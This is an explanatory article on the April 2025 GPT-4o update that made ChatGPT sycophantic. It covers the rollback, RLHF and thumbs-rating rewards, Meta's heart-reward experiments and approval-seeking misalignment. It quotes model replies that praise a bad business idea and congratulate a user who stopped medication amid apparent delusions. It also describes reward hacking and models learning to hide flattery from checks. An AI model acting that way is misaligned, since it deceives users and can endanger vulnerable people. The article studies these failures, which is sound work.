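# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback as a warning about approval-seeking AI

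## What happened in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. It praised users and agreed with them so freely, even about very bad ideas, that OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or the users' own interests.

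The April update lasted about four days, and people still disagree about what kind of failure it was. Some see an early and clumsy case of AI that seeks people's approval instead of serving them. Others see an ordinary mistake in training and testing, or the predictable result of a company wanting people to like its product. They all rely mostly on the same documents, many of which OpenAI wrote.

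### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a long post published on 2 May, gives the fullest account of the dates. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality", as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). That day's entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gave little more detail. It mentioned memory, science and mathematics problems, and "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". OpenAI later conceded that these notes contained too little information, and explained that it had expected the update to be fairly subtle.

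Complaints piled up over the weekend. On OpenAI's forum, the user who opened the thread *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?* listed titles of top Reddit posts from the previous twelve hours, including "Is ChatGPT love bombing me?" and "The new 4o is the most misaligned model ever released". Late on Sunday 27 April, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as BGR reported in *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025). By referring to more than one update, Altman dated the problem to before that week. This fits OpenAI's later wording that the April update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", since the update worsened an existing tendency.

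OpenAI made its first repair that same night by editing the system prompt, a block of instructions that a developer places before every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. The model processes these instructions along with the user's messages, so editing them changes its behaviour at once, without retraining. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator extracted the wording from before and after the change, and Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, compared the two. The old prompt included "Try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

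OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to training, and in part to a new signal built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had seemed to blame the system prompt when he wrote on X that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", a post that VentureBeat quoted in *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy and flattery* (2025). But according to Willison, OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" phrase was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. Other observers had noticed that the phrase was much older than the fault.

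The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took around 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable while it switched versions. Tom Gerken reported for the BBC in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that free users got the old version back before paying users did. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* noted that everybody had it by late Tuesday. That day OpenAI published a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", so that the model drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The post also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

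In its post of 2 May, OpenAI described a model that had pleased users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", and acknowledged that this raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It also disclosed that some of its testers had felt uneasy before the launch and that the company had gone ahead anyway. The version it restored also flattered users to some extent. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT, through further updates, until 13 February 2026.

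### What the model wrote

In the best-known exchange, a Reddit user jokingly asked for an opinion on a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". Willison (2025) reproduced much of the answer, in which the model called the idea genius and "performance art disguised as a gag gift", and praised the user's thinking on production, safety and marketing. According to the title of the Reddit post, ChatGPT also recommended investing $30,000 in the business.

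Josh Whiton, a self-described "AI philosopher", tested the model by asking about his IQ in deliberately misspelled and ungrammatical English. VentureBeat reported that the model estimated 130 to 145 and told him that comparing him to most people "almost insults the quality of mind you're aiming to develop". Another user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster, in a parody of the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. The model replied that the choice was not wrong and only revealed that "you valued the toaster more than the cows and cats". CNN (2025), which published the exchange, called the scenario clearly made up.

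Two exchanges about medication alarmed people. In one, a user said they had stopped their meds and begun a "spiritual awakening journey". GPT-4o replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." OpenAI declined to comment to the BBC on this case, and none of the reports established whether the user had stopped taking their medication.

The other message was worse. Its writer claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, who were responsible for the radio signals coming through the walls. A doctor would read that as a probable description of psychosis. The model congratulated the writer on "taking control of your own life" and told them, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." The X account @AISafetyMemes, a frequent critic of AI companies, had written this message as a test, and a follow-up article in VentureBeat (2025) described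 a user "pretending to espouse paranoid delusions". Even Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a careful summary by four former US government technologists, lists the exchange as something "a user claimed" and leaves out that the user was acting.

Many of these exchanges were tests or jokes. That matters a great deal when judging harm, since nobody stopped taking a drug because of the radio-signals reply. It matters much less when judging how the model would answer someone who sincerely typed those words, since the model would have had the same text to respond to. The bigger weakness of the screenshots is selection. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, earlier conversation can influence them, and people share the shocking ones. One participant in the OpenAI forum thread found the model unchanged apart from being chattier. The screenshots therefore show that the model could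 write such things, but not how often it did.

The flattery also appeared in ordinary use. Sharon Goldman (2025) wrote in Fortune's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that the model called her material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer" when she asked for feedback on ideas for an outline. She enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. OpenAI never disputed the general pattern, and its admission is better evidence than any of the screenshots because the company could see far more conversations than any journalist.

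### How a chat model is trained

Developers build a model like GPT-4o in stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous quantity of text. Each wrong guess slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Given a question, it may well continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

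The second stage is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's engineers collect ideal responses, "written by humans or existing models" as the company put it, and train the network to imitate them. After this training, the network answers users instead of just continuing their text.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. As OpenAI described it in its post of 2 May, the trainers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, and rate each one. They then adjust the weights to make responses like the high-rated ones more likely and responses like the low-rated ones less likely, and they repeat this a very large number of times. A score used in this way is called a reward signal. It can come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct, or from people, usually through a second model that has learned to predict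 which answers people prefer. Training on a measure learned from human judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Developers use several reward signals at once. OpenAI listed some of the questions behind its own: are the answers correct, are they helpful, do they follow the company's rules, are they safe, do users like them. It did not publish the formula that combines them, but the simplest version is a weighted sum:

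R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each r is the score a response gets on one signal, and each w is the weight given to that signal. For example, suppose a blunt answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.3 for being liked, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 0.9 and being liked has a weight of 0.1, the blunt answer has the higher total, 0.75 to 0.63. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer has the higher total, 0.72 to 0.60, even though the answers are the same and nobody decided to reward flattery.

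Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for about three days in November 2023, contrasted the two later stages of training in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* (2025). Imitation makes a model act more like the average of its examples, and when it goes wrong the model's responses become perfunctory. Reinforcement learning makes a model produce more of whatever kind of result earned the reward. It goes wrong when the model finds an easy way to score well on the training measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture, which is usually called reward hacking.

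The score does not include the reason it was given. A high rating produces the same sort of adjustment whether the response earned it by being kind, being right, or telling the rater what they wanted to hear, and the developers cannot simply inspect the weights to see which of these the network has learned.

By its own count, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024 that focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, it ran new post-training (the stages after pretraining) and usually merged many separately tested adjustments into a single model.

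### What OpenAI's own rules said

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models obey such documents, dates the first version to May 2024 and revisions to February and April 2025. The February version already included the rule "Don't be sycophantic." Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, listed it among the "user-level" rules, which are defaults that the user, or someone else with the authority, can override.

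The Model Spec dated 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, said that the assistant is meant to help people, not to flatter them or agree with everything they say (OpenAI, 2025). On factual questions, the substance of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question or which side the user has taken. On matters of taste, a user who asks for criticism should get a sounding board, not "a sponge that doles out praise". The document also ruled out white lies. Another guideline told the model to assume that users' long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking, and to point out briefly when a conversation seems to be heading away from those goals.

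The answers forbidden in that document's worked examples are much milder than those in the April screenshots. In one example, a user shares a haiku about eating McRib fries in a hotel room. The response marked as a violation offers brief, pleasant praise without mentioning that the poem ignores the usual 5-7-5 syllable pattern. By that standard, telling someone that an idea for selling excrement is genius is clearly a violation.

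*SpecEval* uses the April update as an example of the gap between what developers promise and how their models behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman it was concerning that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". It is debatable whether the model had goals in any strong sense, but its behavior clearly conflicted with the written rule. The problem had also been foreseen.

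The Model Spec affects a model's behaviour only so far as OpenAI turns it into training examples, reward signals and tests. OpenAI lists both agreement with the Model Spec and "do users like them" among the things its reward signals try to capture. The written rule against flattery was therefore competing, within the same total score, with a measure that flattery could raise.

### When a failure counts as a warning shot

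People in AI safety use the military term "warning shot" for a failure small enough to recover from that reveals a larger danger in time to act on it. The larger danger here is that developers keep training increasingly capable systems on human approval until the systems learn to win it through deception or manipulation that people can no longer detect. GPT-4o's sycophancy was far milder, and people disagree about whether it is connected to that danger at all.

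Published definitions of a warning shot depend heavily on how people react. *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry on the explainer site AISafety.info, defines one as "a dangerous event that sparks concern about risks from advanced AI" and could lead people to take forceful steps against those risks. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) adds that a warning shot succeeds only if effective action follows. Its criteria include that the event comes early enough, makes an impression, surprises people, and seems to them to have been caused by AI. Whether AI was really responsible is not critical under this account.

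The essayist Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, objects to the whole notion of a warning shot, which he calls "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible has happened yet, someone can always dismiss the event as an easily patched bug. Defining a warning shot by people's reactions is then circular, since the event that would convince a sceptic is just whichever event does. Gwern was writing about Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023 and became a running joke.

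The circularity goes away if one condition concerns the failure itself rather than how people react to it. The April update was then a warning shot if it shared a cause with the larger failure that people fear, and if people recognised this and acted on it. Whether the two failures share a cause doesn't depend on whether anyone notices or is frightened. Alarm alone isn't recognition, because people have to connect the small failure to the larger one for the right reason. Their action also has to address the cause. OpenAI restored the previous model within days, which removed the symptom but could not by itself change how the company would train the next one.

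*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* (2026) connects GPT-4o with two other incidents, putting it first in a list of three OpenAI "warning shots". It is harder to establish from outside the company that they share a cause. John Pressman, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, complained that OpenAI's explanation had too little detail for anyone to know "whether this was a deployment booboo or a five alarm fire". He thought that not knowing was a bigger problem than the model's behaviour.

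### Flattering by habit and seeking approval

Misalignment, in the broad sense, is a mismatch between how an AI system behaves and what its developers intend. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, co-wrote a paper that treats sycophancy as misalignment in this sense, and the April update fits the definition. Approval-seeking misalignment is a narrower kind, in which a model aims for high ratings from people even when that conflicts with their interests.

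To say that a model "aims" at approval is to make a claim about what stays constant when circumstances change, and it need not imply consciousness or feelings. A model with only a habit of flattery praises users because training made praise likely, and it will keep praising a user who finds praise repellent. A model that aims at approval would be blunt with that user, because that user rewards bluntness. It would also do things that don't look like flattery, such as hiding a mistake the user is unlikely to find. The habit is a nuisance and sometimes dangerous, but developers can see it. The aim is more worrying because the model would adapt its behavior to whatever they check.

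Writers on the episode often don't distinguish between a model that aims to win approval and one that has a habit of flattering or agreeing. The Georgetown brief, for instance, defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model will "single-mindedly" pursue human approval, which describes an aim, but its examples are mainly gushing or credulous replies, which a habit would explain just as well. If anything, the crudeness of the April update is slight evidence of habit, because a capable approval-seeker would have adapted to users who disliked flattery. One user quoted by VentureBeat complained that the model was ignoring custom instructions, the standing requests through which people can ask for a different manner, and was amazed that users had wanted less of a yes-man and got more of one.

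That is weak evidence, because an incapable approval-seeker might have missed it. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, wrote that people had noticed only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant", and expected later systems to be harder to catch. Adler worried that a developer who trains a model not to be sycophantic may instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". A habit of flattery may also become an aim. Mowshowitz suggested that once training has rewarded flattery enough, a model "may develop a generalized drive to do that sort of thing", which developers would find extremely difficult to remove.

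## How user ratings made the model flatter

OpenAI thought the flattery came from combining several changes in the April update. These included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it alone.

OpenAI was definite about only part of this explanation. It stated as fact that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Its "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". It only "believed" the central step, that the changes together had weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company added that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, since it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

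OpenAI did not say what the primary reward signal was, how much weight each signal had, how it converted a click into a score, or what the "others" were. It also did not report retraining the model with one component left out, which is the usual way to test whether that component mattered. The claim that user ratings made the model flatter therefore rests on OpenAI's judgment and on evidence from elsewhere that ratings can have this effect.

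The ratings may not have been new to OpenAI's training. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, took the company to mean that it had never before used thumbs data as a reward. Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's post, was surprised by this because the company had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. But in its shorter post of 29 April, OpenAI had described "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback" as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. These descriptions could both be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings only indirectly, for instance to pick out good answers for the model to imitate, and began scoring answers with them during reinforcement learning in April.

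### Changes that pass alone and fail together

An invented example makes the combination story easier to judge. Suppose a user asks for the model's opinion of a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank reply or a flattering one. The frank reply scores 0.6 higher on the primary reward. The developers are considering two new rewards, A and B, that each measure in some way whether users like a reply. The flattering reply scores 0.6 higher on each of them.

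The developers try A by itself, with a weight of 0.7 on the primary reward and 0.3 on A. The frank reply's lead in the weighted sum is

0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.24

They try B by itself and get the same result. Both changes look fine, so they ship both, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3:

0.4 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.12

Now the flattering reply leads by 0.12. The new rewards both push in the same direction, and they also take weight away from the primary reward. In this example, flipping the result takes both effects. If the developers had kept the primary reward at 0.7 and added A and B on top, the frank reply would still have led by 0.06. OpenAI's statement that the changes "weakened the influence" of its primary signal could mean that the signal's weight was cut, that new signals outweighed it, or both.

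A lead in reward does not translate directly into behaviour, because developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from the version it started as. Without such a penalty, a model trained hard on an imperfect reward tends to end up producing strange, degenerate answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard version of this arrangement, in which training looks for the response probabilities that maximise

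average reward − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible solution has an exact form:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In this formula π₀(y) is the chance that the starting model gives reply y, r(y) is the reply's total reward, and Z rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to 1. (Shapira and colleagues multiply the reward by β instead of dividing by it, so their β is the reciprocal of this one.) With only two possible replies, Z cancels out, and the formula becomes a rule about odds:

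new odds of flattery = old odds × exp(flattery's lead / β)

If the starting model flatters 20% of the time, its odds of flattering are 0.25. With β at 0.1 and A or B alone, the flattering reply's lead is −0.24, so the odds fall to 0.25 × exp(−2.4), or about 0.023, which is a 2% chance of flattery. With both A and B, the lead is 0.12, so the odds rise to 0.25 × exp(1.2), or about 0.83, which is a 45% chance.

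| Rewards and weights (all invented) | Frank reply's lead | Chance of flattery after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary alone (1.0) | 0.60 | 0.06% |
| Primary with A or B (0.7, 0.3) | 0.24 | 2% |
| Primary with A and B on top (0.7, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.06 | 12% |
| Primary with A and B, reweighted (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | −0.12 | 45% |

Each change did some harm by itself, raising the chance of flattery from well under 0.1% to about 2%. That is still far below the model's starting rate of 20%, so a developer looking at either trial could reasonably call it a success.

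Because of the exponential, flattery can increase even if nobody changes the reward weights. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05, which amounts to training harder on the same rewards, raises flattery to 73% with the same lead of 0.12.

The size of the shift also depends on the starting point. Shapira and colleagues prove that it scales with p(1 − p), where p is the chance of the behaviour before training, so the reward has little effect on a model that almost never flatters. If the imaginary model had started at 1% instead of 20%, the final mixture would have raised it only to about 3%. But by Altman's own account, GPT-4o was already flattering users before the April update.

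The example is simpler than the real case in an important way, because OpenAI identified only one new reward. Memory and fresher data are not obviously rewards, and the company did not explain how either could have favoured flattery, so B stands for whatever else pushed in the same direction. Real training also only approximates the formula. Still, the arithmetic shows that OpenAI's account is coherent, because a team can test every change separately, find nothing wrong, and still ship a much more flattering model.

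### From a click to a reward

To train a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a developer has to turn occasional clicks into a score for every reply the model writes. The most detailed reconstruction of how OpenAI did this is *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, by the RLHF researcher Nathan Lambert (2025). A standard reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts it until the answer a person preferred scores higher. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer without comparing it to another. Lambert supposed that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict these single ratings, which he called unusual but perfectly possible, and that the result "likely proved too easy to over-optimize against".

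Over-optimisation happens because a reward model only estimates what people like. The estimate is roughly right for the kinds of answers in the reward model's training data, but a chat model trained hard enough to get high scores will end up producing answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Single ratings probably make this worse. When a person compares two answers, the question, the person and their mood are the same for both, so they cancel out, but all three can affect a single rating. Someone who has just finished a birthday poem for their daughter and someone stuck on a tax form will click differently even if both got equally good help. A model trained to predict those clicks will learn partly what good answers look like and partly what cheerful conversations look like.

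Meta ran an experiment very close to the one Lambert described, and published the reward weights it used. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so the team assembled a million examples in which 10% had hearts, and trained a model to predict whether a reply would earn one. They then trained three versions of a chat model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

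People left 9.7% more hearts with the weight at 0.1 and 28% more at 0.3, while scores on the helpfulness reward fell by 4% and 16%. The tone became more "positive and bubbly", and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies. They also said goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher one, and in the worst cases the most heavily trained version said goodbye on every turn to a user typing gibberish. This happened because people often leave a heart when a conversation is ending, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one.

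This is reward hacking, and it supports OpenAI's account. Helpfulness dropped even though Meta never lowered the weight on it, so adding a new reward can weaken an old one. The heart predictor was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. A reward like that cannot limit flattery on matters of fact, so some other signal has to.

The comparison is limited because Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy as such, and a heart has no negative counterpart, whereas OpenAI's signal included thumbs-down. The weight given to the signal clearly matters too. At a weight of 0.1, the team saw no blatant hacking and judged the balance healthy, so Lambert's remark that reinforcement learning "will always hillclimb on the simplest" of several rewards looks too strong. OpenAI never said whether its weight was closer to Meta's cautious setting or its aggressive one.

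Another team at Meta was more cautious about using thumbs-up ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes chat characters built for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with the explicit goal of keeping people talking. The team also trained a model to predict thumbs-up, but used it only to help select replies for the chat model to imitate. The main reward came from trained annotators comparing pairs of replies. The team relied less on users' reactions because that data stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, and considered it an open question how to use the data well in reinforcement learning.

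The same project produced a clear case of over-optimisation. Version 12 of the characters had a win rate above 70% according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but engagement among actual users fell.

### Why people who ask tend to reward agreement

The model's tendency to agree with users has to do with who rates its answers. Lambert quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left the company, on whether the person who judges the answers should be the same person who wrote the prompt. Schulman called this choice "important and understudied" and wrote that sycophancy "probably results" when one person does both, as users always do when they give thumbs ratings.

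Shapira and colleagues give a reason why this would matter even if nobody enjoyed flattery. Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure colds and asks for help getting some. A reply that goes along with the mistake will look more accurate to this user than one that corrects it, so the user can rate both honestly and still reward the false one. An independent rater is less likely to share the misconception, and so more likely to prefer the correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on independent ratings. They did not test this, and OpenAI did not say who supplies the judgments behind its primary signal. If paid raters do, the conjecture would explain fairly well why that signal had restrained sycophancy and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not.

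Independent raters can also favour sycophantic responses. The best-known early evidence is a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. According to Shapira and colleagues, it found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

Raters' preference for agreement does not always carry over into the reward. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, whether the reward favours agreement depends on the average strength of raters' preferences between agreeing and correcting replies, measured in log-odds, rather than on how many comparisons agreement wins. A few cases in which agreement is obviously terrible can therefore outweigh many in which it is mildly pleasant. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that 60% of raters prefer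 the agreeing reply in nine comparisons out of ten, and 99% prefer the correction in the tenth. The average log-odds for agreement are slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6 ≈ −0.09), so the reward would favour correction.

In an experiment, the same researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies got the higher average score. The researchers then drew several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers made the output more sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where it favoured correction.

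This result only partly supports the claim that RLHF causes sycophancy. On most of these prompts, truthful answers earned a higher reward, and optimising for it helped. But a chat model trained with reinforcement learning was still more sycophantic overall than the corresponding model without it. The experiment also covers only factual errors, and its reward models did not learn from ChatGPT's users. It doesn't measure the gushing praise and emotional validation of April 2025, which often contain no fact for a rater to check.

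Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest repair, which is to subtract a penalty from the scores of agreeing replies that is just large enough to return those replies to their starting frequency. In the business-plan example, the penalty would be 0.12, the same as the flattering reply's lead. This repair requires a detector that reliably recognises agreement, even when a reply conveys it through selective framing, and training against a faulty detector risks more reward hacking.

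Keeping the thumbs-down and dropping the thumbs-up might not have solved the problem, because users may also give a thumbs-down to answers they don't want to hear. A user who is told that their business plan is hopeless may well do so. Meta's heart predictor gave low scores to some proper refusals, since people seldom like being refused. Still, OpenAI said a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", and both Lambert and Lowe were more suspicious of the thumbs-up.

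Either button also records a user's reaction just after reading, before they have acted on the advice. This is presumably what OpenAI meant by "short-term feedback" in its first explanation. Emmett Shear wanted developers to stop using training signals from users altogether. He argued that it is tolerable for a model to exploit flaws in a maths test and give answers that don't hold up, but that a model trained on user ratings can exploit flaws in people's minds. Whether such training also creates a broader drive to win approval is a separate question.

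### Memory and the narcissism profile

OpenAI had seen memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, worsen sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. The timing suggests that memory may have contributed, because OpenAI had rolled out an improved version that same month. *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, by Zewe, describes research at MIT and Penn State that offers some independent support. The research found that, over long conversations, such features often make a model more likely to agree too readily or to mirror the user's point of view. A plausible mechanism is that the model can flatter users more effectively by using stored details about their opinions and the accomplishments they are proud of.

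Mikhail Parakhin, who had led Microsoft's work on Bing, linked the sycophancy to how people reacted to memory profiles. He wrote on X that when his team was first shipping memory, they planned to let people see and edit the profile the system had compiled about them. But people were "ridiculously sensitive" and protested at lines such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", so the team had to hide the profiles. Parakhin said he had argued with his colleagues about this until they showed him his own profile, which upset him badly. "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF," he concluded, as The Decoder quoted. He added that a model trained this way stays sycophantic whether memory is on or off, and that maintaining a separate, blunter model would cost too much.

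The story has often been misreported. The Decoder said that it was about ChatGPT and that Parakhin worked for Spotify. But Willison (2025) identified Bing as the subject of the remark about profiles, and BetaKit's *Shopify taps Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin as its new CTO* reported that Shopify had hired him. Microsoft worked closely with OpenAI, so Parakhin may have known something about ChatGPT's training too, but Latent Space's *Please stop forcing Clippy on those who want Anton* cautioned that it is unclear how far he speaks for OpenAI.

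If Parakhin is right, memory led to flattery in quite a different way from the one OpenAI described. OpenAI described an effect within a conversation, where remembered details influence the model's answer, and switching memory off should remove it. Parakhin described a decision by developers, who found that candour about users hurt and trained the model to avoid it, which would affect everyone. Romero (2025), in *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells*, went further and inferred from Parakhin's posts that OpenAI had instructed its raters to reinforce flattery. Nothing OpenAI has published supports that, and the thumbs ratings would not have required such instructions, since they came from ordinary users.

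### The system prompt as a rival cause

The remaining possible cause is the system prompt, which OpenAI rewrote on the night of 27 April. Willison (2025) published both versions of the changed passage in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. In the old version, OpenAI instructed the model to adapt to the user's "tone and preference" over the course of a conversation, match their vibe and general way of speaking, keep things feeling natural, and show "genuine curiosity". OpenAI replaced all of this with instructions to "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user", be direct, avoid flattery, and maintain "professionalism and grounded honesty".

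In hindsight, the old prompt's wording looks suspect, especially the word "preference". Matching someone's tone doesn't require accepting their claims, but a model already inclined to agree could easily start doing both. McLaughlin, the OpenAI model designer, seemed to say that this was the fault. If changing the prompt helped, that would also suggest the old prompt was to blame, but wouldn't prove it.

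The effect of OpenAI's prompt edit doesn't show that the old prompt caused the flattery, because OpenAI made two changes at once. It removed the instruction to match the user's vibe and added an instruction not to flatter, which would likely reduce flattery whatever its cause. OpenAI credited the edit with mitigating "much of the negative impact" but replaced the whole model the next day, which would have been odd if the prompt had been the real problem. The instruction to match the user's vibe had also been in use long before the problem appeared.

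The phrase could still have contributed even though it was old, because an instruction that is harmless with one set of weights can be harmful with another. A model that had just been trained to favour agreeable replies might have responded to "adapt to the user's tone and preference" quite differently from its predecessor. On that reading, McLaughlin and OpenAI were both partly right, because retraining was the main cause and the old instruction made the flattery worse.

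OpenAI could have determined how much the new model and the new prompt each contributed to the flattery by running the old and new models with each prompt and counting the flattering replies. Its post contains no such comparison. OpenAI would have needed a way to measure flattery, which its release tests did not include.

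## Why the tests did not stop the release

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o with offline evaluations, safety evaluations, hands-on trials by staff, and an A/B test on a small number of users. The update did well on all of these except the hands-on trials, where some staff had misgivings, but OpenAI released it anyway.

### Tests of skill and safety

An offline evaluation is a fixed set of prompts that a developer runs through a model before release, without live users. OpenAI had sets for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and used the scores to estimate how useful people would find the model. Such tests can show that an update has made a model worse at algebra, but they are unlikely to reveal a fault they weren't designed to measure. None of OpenAI's release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The company said the results "generally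 looked good", especially those on behaviour.

A model can keep nearly all its knowledge and still give way whenever a user pushes. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) showed this by giving GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt that told it to put agreement ahead of accuracy. On a general knowledge exam in which the user expresses no opinion, the agreeable version scored 53.6% and the ordinary version 54.3%. When a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers and arguing for different ones in another test, the agreeable version ended with 8.7% of its answers right, and the ordinary version with 59.6%. A developer who ran only the exam would have seen almost no difference.

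The safety evaluations could block a release, but they looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime. A model usually passes such a test by refusing. Most people who complained in April had no bad intentions, and any harm from the flattery would have been mainly to the users themselves.

OpenAI also tested the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, but it has not published the prompts. Those tests could still have missed the replies about medication, because a model could easily give proper warnings when someone asks whether to stop taking a drug and still congratulate someone who proudly announces that they have already stopped.

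OpenAI also tested for hallucination (stating invented things as fact) and deception, but it had used these tests more to track overall progress than to block a release. It kept two further checks mainly for frontier models, the most capable ones. One tested for severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The other was red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI didn't say whether the April update went through either check.

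Critics have also asked whether OpenAI was testing less than it used to. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report of 10 April that the company had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. Five days later, OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assessed before a release. Both changes look bad in hindsight, but they probably don't explain the failure, because more testing for malicious use would not have measured how the model treated friendly users.

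### The version called HH

The most detailed account of the decision is a November 2025 New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

According to the reporters, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o in slightly different ways, hoping to improve its abilities in science and coding, and vaguer traits such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tested those on some ChatGPT users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure inside the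 company.

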